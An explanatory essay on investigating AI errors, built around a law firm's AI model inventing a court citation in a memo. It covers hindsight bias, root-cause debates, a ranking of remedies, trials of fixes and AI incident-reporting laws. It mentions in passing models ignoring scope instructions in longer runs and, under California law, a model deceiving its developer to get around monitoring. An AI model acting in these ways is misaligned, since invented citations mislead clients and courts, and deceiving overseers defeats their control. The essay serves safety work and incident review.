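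Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution. In a second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

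FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failed attempts to repeat this work and one success, which had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. The effect may therefore be less dependable than the original results suggest.

Hindsight bias is still worth guarding against. Suppose the transcript of the rent memo contains the sentence "The search returned limited results." To someone who knows that the citation is false, this looks like an obvious warning. The firm can check how often the same sentence appears in transcripts of sound memos. If it appears in a fifth of them, it was a poor warning and may have had nothing to do with the error. The firm can also give colleagues a mix of transcripts from sound and faulty memos, each cut off just before the first citation, and ask them to predict which memos were faulty.

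### Whether complex failures have a root cause

Some safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause. The physician Richard Cook argued in his essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents require several faults at once, none of which would be enough alone. He thought that people single one out more because they need to blame something than because they understand the failure. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, argues that investigators construct causes instead of finding them, since they choose where to stop looking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, in which the people, rules and equipment meant to keep a system within safe limits did not do so.

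Their criticism is most persuasive against the "five whys", a method from Toyota. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then asks why about each answer, usually five times, and treats the last answer as the root cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, applies it to a patient who received someone else's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband because it was missing. It was missing because the printer had broken, which happened because a label had jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was badly designed. Another team could start with two patients with similar names sharing a room, and end with a culture of "just get the job done". A fuller diagram of the same incident shows more than 75 causes and contributing factors. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) also warns against relying on the method for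 safety incidents in complex systems.

Defenders of root cause analysis usually take a broader view of it. *Root cause analysis*, from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), describes it as a search for hidden weaknesses in a system as well as for the immediate mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* calls it "probably the most important learning tool" for an organisation with a good safety culture, and recommends using it on near misses too. Peerally and colleagues take a middle position, considering the method promising but objecting to its name because it suggests a single cause.

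The dispute is therefore partly about what "root cause" means, since the nuclear inspectors' definition already allows several. The practical disagreement is about where to look for improvements. After the false citation, a team doing a conventional root cause analysis would test the expired login and the template, change whichever raised the error rate, and look for other tasks with the same fault. A team using Leveson's approach would list every control that should have kept an invented decision from reaching a client, including the developer's training, the database's error messages, the lawyer's review and the partners' deadlines. It would then ask why each was inadequate. A team influenced by Cook and Dekker would spend more time observing how lawyers normally use the assistant and when they check its work, and learning why skipping a check can seem sensible.

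Reruns can help a team decide how much to rely on technical fixes and how much on controls. If restoring the login cuts the number of memos with invented decisions from 40 in 100 to two, across many different requests, the login is worth fixing even if people disagree about what to call the problem. If each of several changes helps only a little, or the errors come back for another reason, the firm should put more effort into its controls. Reruns can't show why a tired lawyer approved the memo, so the firm has reason to study the review even when the technical cause is clear.

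### From reminders to removing the possibility

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people's attention. In Kellogg and colleagues' general version, the best remedy is to design out the hazard, the next best is to put a guard between people and the hazard, and the weakest is to warn people about it. The table adds a step for changes to procedure.

| Strength | In a hospital | At the law firm |
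|---|---|---|
| Weakest: remind or train | Remind staff of the policy on counting sponges | Email lawyers about checking citations, or tell the assistant not to invent decisions |
| Weak to moderate: change the procedure | Add a second check before surgery | Have a second lawyer look up every citation |
| Strong: put up a barrier | Use a scanner that blocks a medicine until the nurse has scanned the right wristband | Use software that will not release a memo until it has matched every citation to a real decision |
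| Strongest: remove the possibility | Remove a dangerous fixture from the room | Let the assistant choose only from decisions in the database, and have ordinary software insert their names |

The ranking is a guide to what to try first, and needs some adjustment for AI. An instruction to a model resembles a reminder to a person, and some instructions do lose their effect as a run gets longer, as the scope reminders did in Anthropic's reruns. But others change a model's behaviour in every test, which few reminders to staff can do. Training a model also differs from training staff, because it changes every copy of the model at once and the effect doesn't fade over the following year. However, the model may improve only in situations like those in its training, which is the main worry of people who object to patching failures one at a time.

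Even the strongest remedy in the table removes only one kind of error, because the assistant could still misstate what a real decision held. A lawyer who sees that every citation is genuine might also check the memo less carefully, so the firm should look for new errors as well as the old one.

A remedy doesn't have to act on the most distant cause. Card points out that a scanner that prevents nurses from skipping the wristband check would probably prevent more mistakes than a better printer, even though the printer is the more distant cause. Similarly, blocking unmatched citations would protect clients from an invented decision whether the login, the template or the model's weights caused it. The firm should still fix the login, because other tasks rely on the database.

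Strong remedies can be difficult to introduce and keep. In the VA medication study, hospitals found changes to equipment and computers the hardest to carry out. Card describes an attempt to protect monuments in Washington from midges by switching on the lights an hour later. This reduced the midges by about 85 per cent, but tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the lights returned to their original schedule. Lawyers will likewise find ways round a citation check that rejects too many genuine court decisions.

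### Checking a fix on fresh cases

A fix that works on the original memo may have been tailored to it. The firm should write new requests that resemble the original request in the ways that seem to matter, such as asking about points of law with few relevant decisions. Whoever designs the fix should not see these requests in advance. The firm should then run the old and new versions of the assistant on them and compare the error rates. If it tested only the new version, it could mistake a low error rate on easy requests for an improvement.

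Testing with difficult requests also takes far fewer memos. Suppose the firm wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fix that halves the error rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If ordinary memos contain an invented decision 1 per cent of the time, it needs about 4,700 memos from each version. It needs only about 80 from each if it uses requests that produce an invented decision 40 per cent of the time. The effect on difficult requests may not carry over exactly to ordinary work, so a smaller sample of normal memos is still useful, mainly for finding side effects. For example, a new instruction may stop the assistant inventing decisions but also make it leave out real ones.

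The firm could also run the kind of trial that Kellogg and colleagues could not find in medicine. For a month, it could randomly assign each new request to the old or new template, with lawyers looking up every citation in both groups so that no client is at extra risk. This would be more reliable than comparing errors before and after the change, because organisations tend to investigate after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better even if they change nothing.

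Counts of reported errors are a poor measure of success, because a firm that takes errors more seriously will hear about more of them. *Close calls up, surgical errors down* describes VA medical centres where reported adverse events fell from 3.21 to 2.4 a month while reported close calls rose from 1.97 to 3.24. The combined total rose slightly, so someone who looked only at that might have concluded that safety was getting worse. The firm can avoid this confusion by reading a random sample of memos at regular intervals, and again whenever the developer updates the model, with equal care each time.

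### What the law requires

Few AI errors trigger a legal duty to investigate. The main laws on AI incidents apply mostly to developers and to serious harm.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What the developer must say or do about the cause | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants | 15 days, or 10 after a death and two for the most widespread harm | Investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action | Not covered |
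| EU code of practice, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Provide a root cause analysis, which can come after the first report | Only as data connected with a serious incident |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Describe the incident briefly | One kind, involving deception by a model |
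| New York's RAISE Act, for large frontier developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Describe the incident briefly | Largely as in California |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", and the code of practice supplies the detail.

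California's definition also mostly requires injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report such deception even if nobody had been hurt.

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to search its past outputs for the same error. The code of practice comes closest, because it calls for related patterns from monitoring. The law firm would not have to report its invented citation under any of them, although lawyers have separate duties to clients and courts.

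### Reporting within days and finding the cause

A deadline of a few days helps other people protect themselves, but it is often too short to establish a cause. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its first explanation of the Claude break-ins. Longer deadlines also cause problems. Peerally and colleagues describe limits of 60 days for hospital investigations in the UK and 45 in the US, and warn that teams under pressure may treat finishing the report as the goal and settle on a cause that suits everyone.

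The EU code deals with this by separating the two tasks. The first report covers what happened, the harm, the model involved and the response so far. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York ask only for a short description, which avoids forcing an early explanation but lets a developer meet its reporting duty without ever telling the state why the incident happened.

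An organisation can follow the EU's approach even when the law doesn't require it. Its first report can list possible causes with the evidence for each. It should also give a date for the next update, because a provisional explanation easily becomes permanent once the urgency has passed.

Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The provider can contain a dangerous system without breaking this rule by switching it off and keeping an exact copy that investigators can run later.
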